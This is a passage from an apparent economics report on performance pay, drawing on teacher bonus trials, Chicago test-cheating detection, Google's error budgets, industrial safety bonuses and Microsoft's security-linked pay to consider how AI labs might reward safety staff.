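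Low effort can't be the whole explanation, because about 20% of the Kenyan teachers were absent too. Another factor is that language lessons help pupils with everything else they read. Muralidharan and Sundararaman compared pupils who had made similar progress in maths and language, and found that those in bonus schools had almost no further advantage in science or social studies. Pupils in bonus schools had apparently improved in these subjects because they had become better at reading and arithmetic, not because teachers had changed how they taught them.

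This differs slightly from the case in which one task makes another easier for the employee. The Indian teachers may have put no extra effort into science, but their rewarded work directly produced some of the unrewarded result. In the model, this makes each unit of measured work more valuable and so justifies a stronger incentive.

The schemes also differed in how much one teacher could affect the reward. Schools in the Indian trial typically had three teachers, while those in New York averaged sixty. With equal class sizes, a 10-point gain in one class raises the school average by 3.3 points if there are three classes, but by less than 0.2 points if there are sixty. Goodman and Turner (2010) found that New York's group bonuses led some teachers to rely on their colleagues' efforts. Maths scores rose slightly where few teachers shared responsibility for the tested pupils. Even in India's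 small schools, individual bonuses raised scores more than group bonuses did after two years (0.28 SD compared with 0.15 SD), although chance could explain the difference.

Fryer doubts that group bonuses or small amounts of money explain why the American schemes failed. He thinks the schemes were more likely too complicated for teachers to tell how their effort would affect the reward. This explanation fits New York's report card, which combined test results, attendance and surveys, better than it fits Nashville, where the researchers had deliberately chosen a simple formula.

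Nashville's teachers seem to have understood the formula and disagreed with it. In the final year, 85% said it ignored important parts of their performance. More than 80% of teachers who missed a bonus rejected the idea that this meant they needed to improve. Springer, Ballou and colleagues (2012) suggest in *Final Report* that this disagreement, together with teachers' belief that they were already doing their best, may explain why the bonuses had no effect.

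The Indian gains continued for as long as researchers followed them. *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan, 2011) reports that pupils who spent all five years of primary school under the individual bonus scored 0.54 SD higher in maths and 0.35 SD higher in language. The first results were therefore not just a burst of enthusiasm, but these findings don't show how much the pupils would retain once the bonuses stopped.

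### Altered answers and neglected pupils

From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and could dismiss the staff of schools that failed to improve. It also held back pupils with low scores. Neither rule affected teachers' pay directly. Jacob and Levitt's *Rotten Apples* (2003) used the city's records to look for teachers or administrators who had altered answer sheets or given pupils the answers.

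They combined two kinds of evidence. If an adult changed the answers, a class should show a large gain one year and a small gain or a fall the next, because the pupils had not learned anything. For each class, Jacob and Levitt ranked both years' gains against those of other classes on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated

(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

A class at the 95th percentile one year and the 10th the next scores 1.71, while a class at the 50th both years scores 0.5. The second sign of cheating was a suspicious pattern in the answers, such as a block of identical answers to difficult questions from pupils who had missed easy ones. In honest classes, a high score and suspicious answers hardly ever occur together, so cheating was likely in classes with both.

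Jacob and Levitt used this method to estimate that at least 4% to 5% of classes had cheated each year. The true figure is probably higher, because the method caught fewer than 60% of cases when they altered six answers for half of the pupils in a class as an experiment. After the 1996 reforms, cheating rose sharply in classes with low scores but not in the others.

In 2002 the city let the researchers check their suspicions by retesting more than a hundred classes under supervision, a few weeks after the original exam. The table shows the gain since the previous year on the original exam and then on the retest, in the exam's own units. The citywide average gain on the original exam was 14.3 in reading and 16.9 in maths.

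| Classes | Reading, original | Reading, retest | Maths, original | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Ordinary gains and suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains and normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

Investigating every large gain would have put the good teachers in the last row under suspicion and missed the classes in the middle row, whose teachers had probably cheated to hide poor results. The retest distinguished all three groups without requiring a confession or any knowledge of how anyone had cheated.

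A target can also distort teaching without any cheating. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and three pupils have scores of 25, 57 and 90. If the school counts only passes, three more marks for the middle pupil are worth more to it than thirty for the weakest. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) compared score gains at different levels of ability in Chicago to look for this effect. After both the 1996 reforms and the national accountability law of 2002, reading and maths scores rose noticeably in the middle of the range but not among the least advantaged pupils, a difference that a citywide average would have concealed. There was only mixed evidence of gains for the strongest pupils.

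The bonus in Andhra Pradesh depended on pupils' average gain, with no pass mark, and any pupil who missed the final test counted as having made no progress. Scores rose by at least 0.1 SD among pupils at every starting level. Outside teams ran the tests and checked who was sitting them, and the researchers found two cases of cheating, both in the second year.

Some distortions are harder to anticipate. Glewwe and colleagues cite research by Figlio and Winicki showing that school districts in Virginia served higher-calorie lunches on important test days. They also cite Koretz's estimate that a scheme in Kentucky raised scores by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined rewards, but by much less on another test.

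### Schemes designed to avoid these failures

The simplest way to keep a maths bonus from drawing effort away from other subjects is to make it depend on those subjects too. Nashville's teachers lost part of their maths bonus if their pupils fell below the city's average progress in any other tested subject they taught. Since the bonus hardly changed anyone's teaching, the trial can't show whether this would have worked.

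An employer can also pay for an input if it knows which one is missing. Fryer describes a trial by Duflo and Hanna in 60 Indian schools, where teachers earned 50 rupees for each day they attended after the first ten days of a month. Teacher absence was 22%, compared with 42% in the other schools, and pupils scored 0.17 SD higher. The result does not show that attendance pay would help where teachers already turn up.

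Washington, DC, rated teachers on both test scores and classroom observation. From 2009, principals and expert teachers from outside the school observed each teacher several times a year. For teachers whose pupils sat the city's tests, observation initially made up 35% of the overall score and pupils' progress 50%. For most other teachers, observation made up more than half. The city dismissed teachers with the lowest rating at once and those in the next band after two consecutive years. Teachers in the top band could earn bonuses of up to $25,000, and a second year in that band brought a permanent pay rise.

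*Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (Dee and Wyckoff, 2015) compared teachers just above and just below the boundaries between these bands. Teachers who fell just inside the band that threatened dismissal were 11 percentage points more likely to leave voluntarily. Those who stayed improved by 0.27 SD of teachers' scores, and teachers close to a large permanent pay rise improved by 0.24 SD. The study measured improvement mainly by the score that determined teachers' pay, so some of the improvement may have come from learning what observers wanted to see. *Teacher Turnover, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement in DCPS* (Adnot, Dee and colleagues, 2017) found that replacing the low-rated teachers who left raised pupils' scores by 0.21 SD in maths and 0.14 SD in reading.

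A trial in Pakistan directly compared managers' judgment with a formula. Andrabi and Brown (2022), in *Subjective Versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, randomly assigned teachers at more than 200 private schools to a flat raise, a raise based on pupils' test scores, or a raise based on the principal's assessment. Both kinds of performance pay raised test scores by similar amounts, but pupils' social and emotional development suffered under the test-score raise. This is the clearest sign of displaced effort in the school trials, and an extra exam in science would not have revealed it.

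*Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants* (Leaver, Ozier and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in Rwanda of a contract that rewarded teachers for both inputs and results. The top fifth of teachers received a bonus of about 15% of annual salary. Half of each teacher's score came from pupils' learning, and half from the teacher's attendance, preparation and conduct of lessons. By the second year, teachers under this contract raised pupils' learning by 0.16 SD more than similar teachers on a fixed wage. The trial did not include a contract that paid for test results alone, so it can't show how much the inputs contributed.

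The Rwandan scheme measured pupils' learning with a method from *Pay for Percentile*, in which Barlevy and Neal (2012) propose paying by rank. The authorities compare each pupil with others who began the year at the same level. If 100 pupils started with the same score and one finishes ahead of 60 others, that pupil contributes 60% to the teacher's result. Moving a weak pupil past five similar pupils counts as much as doing the same for a strong one, so the teacher has no pass mark to aim for. Because only the order counts, the authorities can write a completely new exam every year without matching the last one's difficulty exactly, so teachers can no longer gain by drilling pupils on old papers. Barlevy and Neal suggest using separate tests, with nothing at stake, to track whether the whole system is improving.

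The evidence that ranking works better than simpler schemes is mixed. *Pay by Design* reports a trial in western China that compared several ways of turning pupils' results into bonuses. Ranking worked better than bonuses for average scores or average gains. In Tanzania, Mbiti, Romero and Schipper (2023) found in *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs* that a simple scheme with several pass marks also raised scores among both weak and strong pupils. It was more cost-effective and easier to run than ranking.

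### Who takes the job

Performance pay may also change who becomes a teacher, which a trial limited to existing staff would miss. In India, teachers who had supported performance pay beforehand later achieved larger gains with their pupils, so good teachers apparently had some sense of their own ability. Johnston (2025), in *Preferences, Selection, and the Structure of Teacher Pay*, asked teachers in a Texas district to choose between job offers and found that highly rated teachers were more attracted to performance pay than their colleagues were.

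The Rwandan trial is the best test of whether such pay attracts people with the wrong motives. Leaver and colleagues advertised the bonus in some areas and a fixed wage in others, then unexpectedly reassigned the contracts after teachers had started work. This let them compare people who had applied for different contracts but worked under the same one. Those who had applied for the bonus shared less money in an experiment designed to measure their commitment to pupils, but they taught at least as well as the others. Including the effect of recruitment, the gain in the second year was 0.20 SD. A lab should be cautious about applying this result to safety researchers. Leaver and colleagues could check the recruits' teaching with an exam, but a lab might not find out if less committed recruits neglected work that nobody measures.

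### Research staff have no yearly exam

Most safety staff probably resemble the teachers in Nashville more than those in Andhra Pradesh. They turn up, work long hours and have their own views about what good work is, so a bonus for a safety score they consider superficial may do very little. The Andhra Pradesh results are more relevant where a lab knows that a basic task, such as reading the logs of failed tests, isn't getting done. A modest reward might help there.

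A lab can copy the Indian study's check on unrewarded subjects. For example, it could pay safeguards engineers for blocking attacks that seek help with chemical weapons, and also measure, without rewarding it, how well the filter blocks attacks that seek help with hacking. If both improve, the engineers may have built something that works generally, just as better reading helped students with science. If only the chemical weapons score improves, they may have fitted the filter to that test. Staff surveys are a poor substitute for measuring unrewarded performance, as the Kenyan teachers' answers about homework show.

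The Chicago retest is even easier to copy. Before paying a bonus, the lab could have an outside team write new attacks that fit the same description as the listed ones and test the unchanged filter on them. If the score falls from 99% to 97%, the original result is probably sound, but a fall to 80% suggests the engineers had trained the filter on the listed attacks. The lab should also retest a few teams with ordinary scores, since large gains alone were a poor guide to cheating.

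Ranking is harder to transfer to a lab because it needs many people doing the same job from the same starting point. A lab might have that if it hires forty contractors to attack the same model for a week. It could then rank them on a new model each time, although contractors competing for a bonus have less reason to share useful tricks. Interpretability researchers work on different problems, so a ranking of their results would depend on who had picked easier problems.

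For such researchers, the Pakistani trial offers some support for relying on a manager's judgment. But a school principal can visit classrooms and see how the pupils do each year. To judge the work as well as those principals did, a research manager would have to look at the experiments during a project, including the ones that failed.

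## Evidence from software reliability, security and industrial accidents

Hospitals and schools see results every day, but much of the safety work at an AI lab aims to prevent events that might happen once in several years, which makes its results hard to measure. Engineers who keep large websites running, security teams and refinery managers face the same difficulty, and some of their employers have tied pay to prevention. The evidence is weaker than for doctors and teachers because hardly anyone has run a controlled trial. Most of it comes from practitioners describing their own methods or investigators explaining accidents.

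### Google's error budget

At Google, site reliability engineers keep services running while other teams build new features. The two groups tend to disagree about launches because new features often cause outages. An error budget is a rule that settles these disagreements in advance.

The company sets a reliability target for a service, such as working 99.9% of the time over 30 days. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* defines the error budget as 1 minus the target, which is 0.1% here. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the service may be down for about 43 minutes. Monitoring software deducts each failure from the budget. An outage of 30 minutes would leave 13, and a fault that affected half of all requests for 20 minutes would use up 10. While any budget remains, the developers can launch more or less what they like. Once it is used up, the company freezes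 all changes to the service except urgent security fixes and repairs to whatever is causing the errors. The freeze lasts until some of the budget is restored or a new month begins.

Exceeding the error budget therefore stops launches, but it does not cut anyone's pay. Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* says the rule is meant to give teams permission to work only on reliability when the data show that reliability matters more than new features, not to punish them for missing the target.

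Like a limit on outside consulting, an error budget restricts competing work, but automatically and only when reliability has slipped. It also gives teams no reason to aim for perfect reliability. A team gets no bonus for ending the month with 40 minutes of allowed downtime unused, so it may as well use some of it to try riskier launches.

If the budget resets on the first of each month, a team that overspends on the 28th waits a few days to resume launches, while a team with the same outage on the 2nd could wait four weeks. Google Cloud (2018) recommends a rolling window for this reason. It also warns that developers who keep writing features during a freeze build up a backlog, and that some of those releases will almost inevitably break when launches resume.

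Google also leaves room for judgment. In a Google Cloud example, one outage uses about 30 minutes, or 70%, of the 30-day error budget for a 99.9% target, and ordinary background errors take the service over its limit. The policy still doesn't require a freeze if the reliability engineers think this kind of fault is rare enough or they have dealt with it adequately.

In all of this, Google is describing its own method, and it doesn't compare teams that use error budgets with teams that don't. The best-known wider data come from *Accelerate* (2018), in which Forsgren, Humble and Kim analysed about 23,000 survey responses from people who work in software. Respondents whose organisations released software more often also reported fewer failed changes and faster recovery. This suggests that speed and reliability compete less than people assume, but the respondents were describing their own employers,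 and a well-run company may be good at both.

An AI lab could use an error budget where failures are frequent and each one is tolerable. Suppose a lab wants a monitor to review 99.9% of the actions its AI agents take, and the agents take ten million actions a month. The monthly budget is then 10,000 unreviewed actions. If a new product bypasses the monitor and uses up the budget, the product team can't launch anything else until coverage recovers. This gives the team a reason to care about monitoring without changing safety engineers' bonuses. The method doesn't suit the worst dangers, such as helping someone make a nerve agent, because even one failure would be unacceptable.

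### Reviews that assign no blame

After a serious outage, many software companies hold a blameless postmortem, a review that looks for the causes of a failure without punishing the people involved. Allspaw described the practice at Etsy, an online marketplace, in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012). Engineers explain what they did and when, what they saw, and what they expected to happen. Allspaw argues that people who fear punishment leave out the details that explain the failure, which makes the failure more likely to happen again.

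If an engineer deleted the wrong database, for example, the reviewers would ask why the two databases had nearly identical names and why the system didn't require confirmation. An AI lab could take the same approach to the evaluator whose test software cut the answers short. It would learn more by asking why nothing had flagged the short answers than by asking who should have noticed them.

Aviation has had a similar system since 1976. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or deliberate violations, so pilots can still be blamed for those.

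Two studies of other workplaces support the idea that fear suppresses reports. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, compared eight hospital units whose recorded rates of drug errors differed about tenfold. Units with better leadership and relationships recorded more errors, apparently because their nurses felt freer to talk about them. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) compared medical records with official injury logs at 38 construction companies. Companies with a good safety climate left 47% of reportable injuries out of their logs, while those with a poor one left out 81%. Both studies are correlational, and eight units is a tiny sample. Still, a hospital that paid bonuses for low recorded error rates would probably have rewarded the wrong units.

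A lab should keep incident reviews out of performance files, because engineers will not speak freely in a review if their manager will use the transcript to set their bonus. The lab can still reward people for reporting problems early or investigating them well.

### Repair times

Software companies often track the mean time to repair, which is the average time between the start of an incident and its end. A few long incidents usually dominate this mean, so it is a less reasonable target than it sounds. If nine incidents last 20 minutes each and a tenth lasts ten hours, the tenth raises the mean from 20 minutes to 78.

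The mean is also easy to manipulate. If the same team starts recording trivial faults and logs ten five-minute ones, its mean falls from 78 minutes to about 42, although it repairs nothing faster. Staff can also delay declaring an incident until they know how to fix it.

In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič (2021), an engineer at Google, used real incident records to simulate companies that had improved and companies that had not. Mean incident duration often moved a good deal when nothing had changed, and it often failed to show real improvements. Nash (2022), in *The VOID Report*, examined almost 10,000 public incident reports and found no relationship between an incident's duration and its severity. Companies choose what to publish, so those reports may not be typical, but a few long incidents can dominate the mean whether or not they are.

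For flaws that criminals are already exploiting, a lab could instead track the share that its staff fix within 48 hours. A very long repair then counts no more than any other missed deadline.

### A year without incidents

Counts of serious incidents have a different weakness, which is that there are too few to count. Suppose a team has an average of 0.5 serious incidents a year and they occur independently. The chance of a year with none is

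e^(−0.5) = 0.61

so the team has a clean year 61% of the time without improving at all. The table shows what happens if it halves the danger, and what happens if it hides incidents instead.

| What the team does | Actual incidents per year | Recorded incidents per year | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.5 | 0.5 | 61% |
| Halves the danger | 0.25 | 0.25 | 78% |
| Hides half of its incidents | 0.5 | 0.25 | 78% |
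| Hides all of its incidents | 0.5 | 0 | 100% |

The second and third rows look the same to anyone who sees only the record. If the lab pays each engineer $40,000 for a clean year, halving the danger raises an engineer's expected bonus by about $6,900. Hiding half of the incidents raises it by the same amount and is presumably much less work. Hiding all of them raises it by $15,700.

Waiting for more data doesn't help much. Over ten years, the unchanged team would expect five incidents and the improved team 2.5. A bonus for two or fewer incidents would go to the improved team only 54% of the time, and to the unchanged team 12%. The lab's staff and models would also change long before the ten years were up.

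It is easier to tell whether a team has improved by counting something more frequent, such as near misses. If the team has 25 near misses a year and halving the danger also halves the near misses, a bonus for 17 or fewer would go to the improved team 92% of the time and to the unchanged team 6% of the time. But this assumes that near misses and serious incidents have the same causes. It also assumes that people keep reporting near misses once a low count earns them money, and near misses are even easier to hide than accidents.

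### Bonuses for low injury counts

In *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimated that 22% of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low rates of reported injury, and that 14% rewarded behaviour such as wearing protective equipment or suggesting improvements.

Many of these rewards go to a whole crew. If 20 workers each receive $500 for a month without a recorded injury, a worker who reports a sprained wrist costs the crew $10,000. That can discourage reporting even if no colleague threatens the worker.

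Safety experts told the GAO that such schemes may discourage people from reporting injuries, but the GAO found only six studies of safety incentive programmes, and the two that looked at reporting found no relationship. The case against injury bonuses therefore depends more on expert opinion and individual cases than on statistics. There is better evidence that, more generally, companies press people to understate injuries. In an earlier GAO survey, from 2009, more than a third of occupational health practitioners said that companies or workers had pressed them to give insufficient treatment in order to keep an injury off the record or make it look less serious.

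Since 2018, guidance from the American workplace safety regulator has allowed employers to reward low injury rates if they also take steps to keep workers reporting injuries, such as rewarding people who identify hazards.

### The wrong kind of safety

An injury count can mislead even if everyone reports honestly. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (2007), by a panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker, distinguished personal safety (preventing accidents such as falls and cuts) from process safety (preventing fires, explosions and toxic leaks). BP had taken its falling injury rate as evidence that its refineries were safe in both senses.

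Preventing injuries and preventing explosions take different work. Handrails and gloves reduce injuries but do nothing about a corroded pipe, and a refinery can put off replacing the pipe for years without hurting anyone. The injury rate was therefore a distorted measure of explosion risk, because the work that lowered it did little to prevent explosions.

BP's bonuses made this worse. The US Chemical Safety Board (2007) found that the refinery's bonus plan weighted cost control at 50% and safety at 10%, and that the only safety metric was the injury rate. The Baker panel wanted BP to tie a significant part of refinery managers' pay to process safety goals rather than stop paying for safety.

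Transocean paid its executives safety bonuses for 2010, even though its Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded that April, killing 11 people, nine of whom worked for the company. Managers from BP and Transocean were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an accident that had cost anyone a day's work. The following spring, Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been the "best year in safety performance in our Company's history". A quarter of its executives' bonuses depended on the frequency and potential severity of incidents, and the executives received about two-thirds of the possible amount for safety. After a public outcry, they gave that money to a fund for the victims' families.

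The formula had worked as written. Eleven deaths in one event add little to an injury rate measured across a worldwide workforce, so fewer minor injuries elsewhere could outweigh them. Transocean's board could have overruled the result; the year before, it had withheld executives' bonuses after four workers died.

Hopkins and Maslen studied companies in hazardous industries for *Risky Rewards* (2015). They argue that bonuses do affect behaviour, contrary to a common claim among managers, and that annual safety bonuses mostly direct attention to injury rates and away from rare disasters. They would rather reward people for work that controls major hazards, including good reports of bad news. They also point out that executives' long-term share awards, which are usually much larger than their annual bonuses, tend not to be tied to major hazards at all. The book relies mainly on interviews and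 case studies, so it is better evidence of how such schemes go wrong than of how often they do.

Financial pressure can make workplaces less safe. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, found that injury rates were 5% to 15% higher at companies that only just met or beat analysts' profit forecasts. They attribute this to heavier workloads and cuts in safety spending. A launch date could put similar pressure on an AI lab, and a small safety bonus would have to counteract it.

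An AI lab could easily repeat BP's mistake. Small failures, such as a chatbot swearing at a customer, are common and visible. A lab that paid staff to reduce them would see steady progress, and might take that as evidence that its models were also less likely to help someone attack a power grid.

### Boeing's new formula

In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Boeing had delivered the plane without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. Two months later, the company changed how it calculated annual bonuses. In the division that makes passenger planes, financial results had determined 75% of the bonus score, while operational goals, including safety and quality, had determined 25%. Under the new formula, safety and quality determined 60%. Employees also had to complete safety and quality training to receive a bonus.

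This was a far larger change than most companies make, and Boeing's later record is somewhat encouraging. After the accident, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month. In September 2025 the agency let Boeing resume issuing some of the safety certificates for its own planes, and in October it raised the production limit to 42 a month.

We can't credit the bonus formula for this, because nobody has separated its effect from those of other changes at Boeing. The FAA had put more inspectors in the factories, a new chief executive had taken over, and a strike had stopped most production for seven weeks in late 2024. Boeing was also buying back the supplier that made the fuselages.

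In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, before the change. According to the FAA, a Boeing employee pressed a colleague who approved planes on the agency's behalf to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the colleague had already decided that the plane did not meet the standards. A formula with a 60% weight on quality might make employees less likely to apply such pressure, but if the score counts recorded defects, it also gives them a reason to want the colleague to stay quiet.

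### Microsoft's pay for security

In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge credentials for email accounts. They read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft could have prevented the attack and that the company's security culture was inadequate. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Microsoft also published a theory of how the hackers got the key, and when it realised it had no evidence for this, it took months to issue a correction.

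The board advised Microsoft to consider postponing new features until it had made substantial security improvements, the same remedy used when a service exceeds its error budget. In June 2024, several former employees told the investigative news organisation ProPublica that product managers had little motivation to fix security flaws quickly because their pay depended on releasing new products and features.

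Microsoft announced in May 2024 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security. Brad Smith, its president, told Congress in June that from July, one third of the individual assessment in each senior leader's bonus would concern only cybersecurity. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, also asked the board to reduce his bonus for the year just ending. He received $5.2 million, about half of what the formula would have paid.

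The new rule's first year ended in June 2025. According to Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement to shareholders, Nadella's target bonus for that year was $7.5 million. A formula based on financial results determined 70% of it, and the board's judgment determined the rest.

| Part of the bonus | Weight | Score out of 200% | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial results | 70% | 117% | $6,142,500 |
| Security | 10% | 140% | $1,050,000 |
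| Product, customers and stakeholders | 10% | 160% | $1,200,000 |
| Culture | 10% | 155% | $1,162,500 |
| Total | 100% | 127.4% | $9,555,000 |

Security counted for one third of Nadella's individual assessment, and so for a tenth of his cash bonus. It was his lowest score in the three categories the board judged. If it had matched the average of the other two, he would have earned $131,250 more, in a year when his total pay was about $96 million.

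The pay terms still favour growth over security by a wide margin, because the share awards are much larger and none of their metrics concerns security. Nadella's target award was worth $50 million. That year's metrics all measured revenue growth, and the result was then adjusted for how Microsoft's shares performed against those of other large companies. Growth in Azure, its cloud business, had a weight of 35%, or $17.5 million at target. Xbox content and services had 15%, or $7.5 million, ten times the amount tied to security.

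For the other four executives in the pay tables, the individual assessment makes up half of the cash bonus, so security should determine about a sixth of the bonus. Microsoft published only one combined score for each of them, between 140% and 157%, which means shareholders can't tell whether anyone did badly on security.

Microsoft's reasons for Nadella's score mostly describe effort. They include assigning the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to a security programme, making progress in all six of its parts and helping more than 700 rural hospitals. They do not include a count of breaches, which is defensible because one year's count of rare incidents provides little information. But it means the board judged whether Microsoft had worked hard on security, which is easier to show than whether customers had become safer.

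In July 2025, a few weeks after the assessed year ended, hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into about 400 organisations. Microsoft's first repair, earlier that month, had been incomplete. One attack, or one year without any, can't show whether the pay rule worked. Microsoft also changed its training, management and engineering priorities at about the same time as it introduced the rule, so even years of data would not isolate the effect of pay.

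According to the 2026 proxy statement, Nadella's pay was $90.6 million, about 6% less than the year before. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, cites a report that a 5% fall in Xbox content revenue helped reduce Nadella's cash bonus.

Microsoft's performance review is the part of its scheme that most resembles a rule for a lab's ordinary staff. In August 2024, the company made security a core priority for every employee. Kathleen Hogan, then head of human resources, told staff in an internal memo published by The Verge that managers would consider their contribution to security when recommending rewards. Employees had to describe what they had done, and there was no common score to maximise.

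This gives people credit for work that a metric would miss, such as persuading a colleague to drop a risky design. But it depends on managers who can recognise that work and want to reward it. According to former employees who spoke to ProPublica, some of those managers had been paid for years to release features.

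## Bonus, judged review or promotion

Microsoft's rule for ordinary staff lets managers decide the reward. A lab could instead set the reward by formula, or keep pay fixed for the year and count good work towards promotion. Most large employers probably use a mixture of these.

With a bonus formula, staff know in advance what they can earn, a court can enforce the promise, and a manager who dislikes someone cannot lower the result. A formula suits a task such as completing 60 agreed tests, but not doubting a test result, because nobody can specify beforehand which results deserve doubt. In a judged review, which economists call subjective evaluation, people assess performance without a formula and can reward that doubt afterwards.

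### Using judgment to correct a metric

The standard model of judged pay comes from *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994). The 1993 working paper opens with companies whose pay formulas backfired. Sears, for example, paid car mechanics based on the profit from repairs that customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into unnecessary repairs. Many employers avoid this by also using judgment to set pay. Investment banks do so even for traders, whose results they can measure daily.

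In the model, the same effort sometimes creates value and raises a metric. On other days it creates value that the metric misses, or a little effort raises the metric and achieves almost nothing. As in Baker's 1992 model, only the employee knows which kind of day it is. Let v be the variance of this mismatch, so that v = 0 for a perfect metric. If the employer can use only a formula, the best incentive strength is

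b = 1 / (1 + v)

where b = 1 would pay the employee the full value of the work. If a judged bonus already pays a share j of that value, the formula has less left to do:

b = (1 − j) / (1 + v)

At v = 1, a formula used alone should set b to 0.5. Adding a judged bonus with j = 0.6 lowers that b to 0.2. If managers could judge perfectly and staff believed their promises, j could be 1 and the lab would not need the metric.

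A manager can also keep the metric and judge how much it should count. If a filter's score rises by five points because colleagues trained a better underlying model, the safeguards engineer's manager can discount the gain. Next quarter, the manager can give extra credit for a one-point gain that took a month of difficult work on a single dangerous attack. Baker and colleagues describe such contracts as deliberately vague, since everyone knows how the employer measures performance but not exactly what it will pay for it.

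### Why staff have to believe the promise

No court can enforce a promise to reward good judgment. After an excellent year, the lab can save money by telling the employee that the year was merely adequate. What stops it, in the model, is that staff would never trust such a promise again. The lab keeps its word if

G / r ≥ J

where J is the judged bonus it owes, G is how much more it earns each year when staff trust it, and r is the rate at which it discounts the future.

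Suppose a lab owes an evaluator $100,000, trust is worth $20,000 a year and r is 10%. Breaking the promise would save $100,000 but lose $200,000 in future value, so the lab pays. Now suppose the lab finds a better metric and could manage fairly well on a formula alone, so trust adds only $8,000 a year. Breaking the promise would then lose only $80,000, which is less than it saves. Staff can work this out too, so they stop responding to the judged bonus. A good but imperfect metric can therefore make a judged scheme unworkable, even if the scheme worked better than the metric does.

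A modest formula bonus can instead help sustain a judged bonus when a formula alone would lose money. It makes the whole arrangement more valuable, so the employer has more to lose by not paying the judged bonus it promised. In one of Baker and colleagues' numerical examples, neither kind of bonus is workable alone, but the two work together over a wide range of distortion in the formula's performance measure.

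The discount rate includes the chance that the relationship will end. With an interest rate of 10% and a 15% chance each year that the lab's reputation stops mattering, perhaps because new managers take over, the effective r is (0.10 + 0.15) / (1 − 0.15), or about 29%. Trust would then have to be worth about $29,000 a year to the lab for a promised $100,000 bonus to be credible. This is a serious weakness of judged bonuses at AI labs, which often change their leaders and plans.

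The model also assumes that nobody makes an effort without a bonus. If safety staff would do much of the work anyway, the lab loses less by breaking its promise. But they can also take a job at a rival, in which case the lab loses more.

Baker and colleagues support the model with case studies, which show that it can explain real pay schemes but don't test it against other explanations. Workers at Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, earned about half their pay from a piece rate and half from a year-end bonus based on their supervisors' ratings. Their pay was about twice the manufacturing average, and their productivity was more than twice the industry's. The bonuses took half of the company's profit before tax and bonuses, so it was strongly tempted to cut them, but its workers were so productive that their trust was worth keeping. IBM, by contrast, pushed staff towards early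 retirement as its prospects worsened in the early 1990s, while appearing to honour its tradition of lifetime employment. Employees were sceptical, and the company came to rely more on measured results for each business unit.

### Favouritism and flattery

A judged review can also distort behaviour, because staff learn what the judge likes. A researcher whose manager enjoys polished demonstrations will spend time polishing them, and one whose manager wants good news before a launch may delay a warning. Managers can also favour their friends. Baker and colleagues note that favouritism is easiest when only the supervisor sees the evidence, since nobody else can tell whether the rating is honest.

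It is harder to cater to the biases of several judges than to those of one. If each judge's bias has a variance of 1 and the biases are independent, the average of four judges' biases has a variance of 0.25. University tenure committees work on this principle, since a candidate who neglected teaching to please one research-minded professor would lose support from the others. Baker and colleagues add that keeping the judges' names confidential makes it even harder to play to their tastes.

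But a committee cannot average away a bias that all its members share. Suppose everyone on a lab's committee wants launches to happen on time, and this adds a common variance of 0.5. The total variance is then 1.5 with one judge, 0.75 with four, and still 0.51 with a hundred. The lab would gain more from adding one judge with no stake in the launch than from adding dozens who want it to go ahead.

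Judges also need to see the work. In the trial in Pakistani schools where principals' judgment worked well, the principals could visit every classroom. Baker and colleagues discuss a law firm, a composite created for teaching, whose founders divided the profits while it was small enough for them to know what every partner did. As the firm grew, a committee of seven took over and relied increasingly on billable hours and fees. Partners complained that the committee knew too little to judge them. A lab that doubles its safety staff in a year may face the same complaint.

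If a lab fixes its total bonus pool before the year starts, it saves no money by giving someone a poor rating, so it has less reason to underrate people. But colleagues then compete for shares of the pool, which may discourage them from helping each other.

### Promotion as an incentive

People also work hard because today's results affect tomorrow's jobs. Economists call these incentives career concerns. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, modelled an employee with no bonus at all, whose wage in each period depends on how able employers think they are. Employers cannot see ability, only results, which combine ability, effort and luck. If s² is the variance of their uncertainty about ability and n² is the variance of luck, they raise their estimate of someone's ability by a fraction

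k = s² / (s² + n²)

of any result above what they expected. The greater k is, the more the employee gains by working hard.

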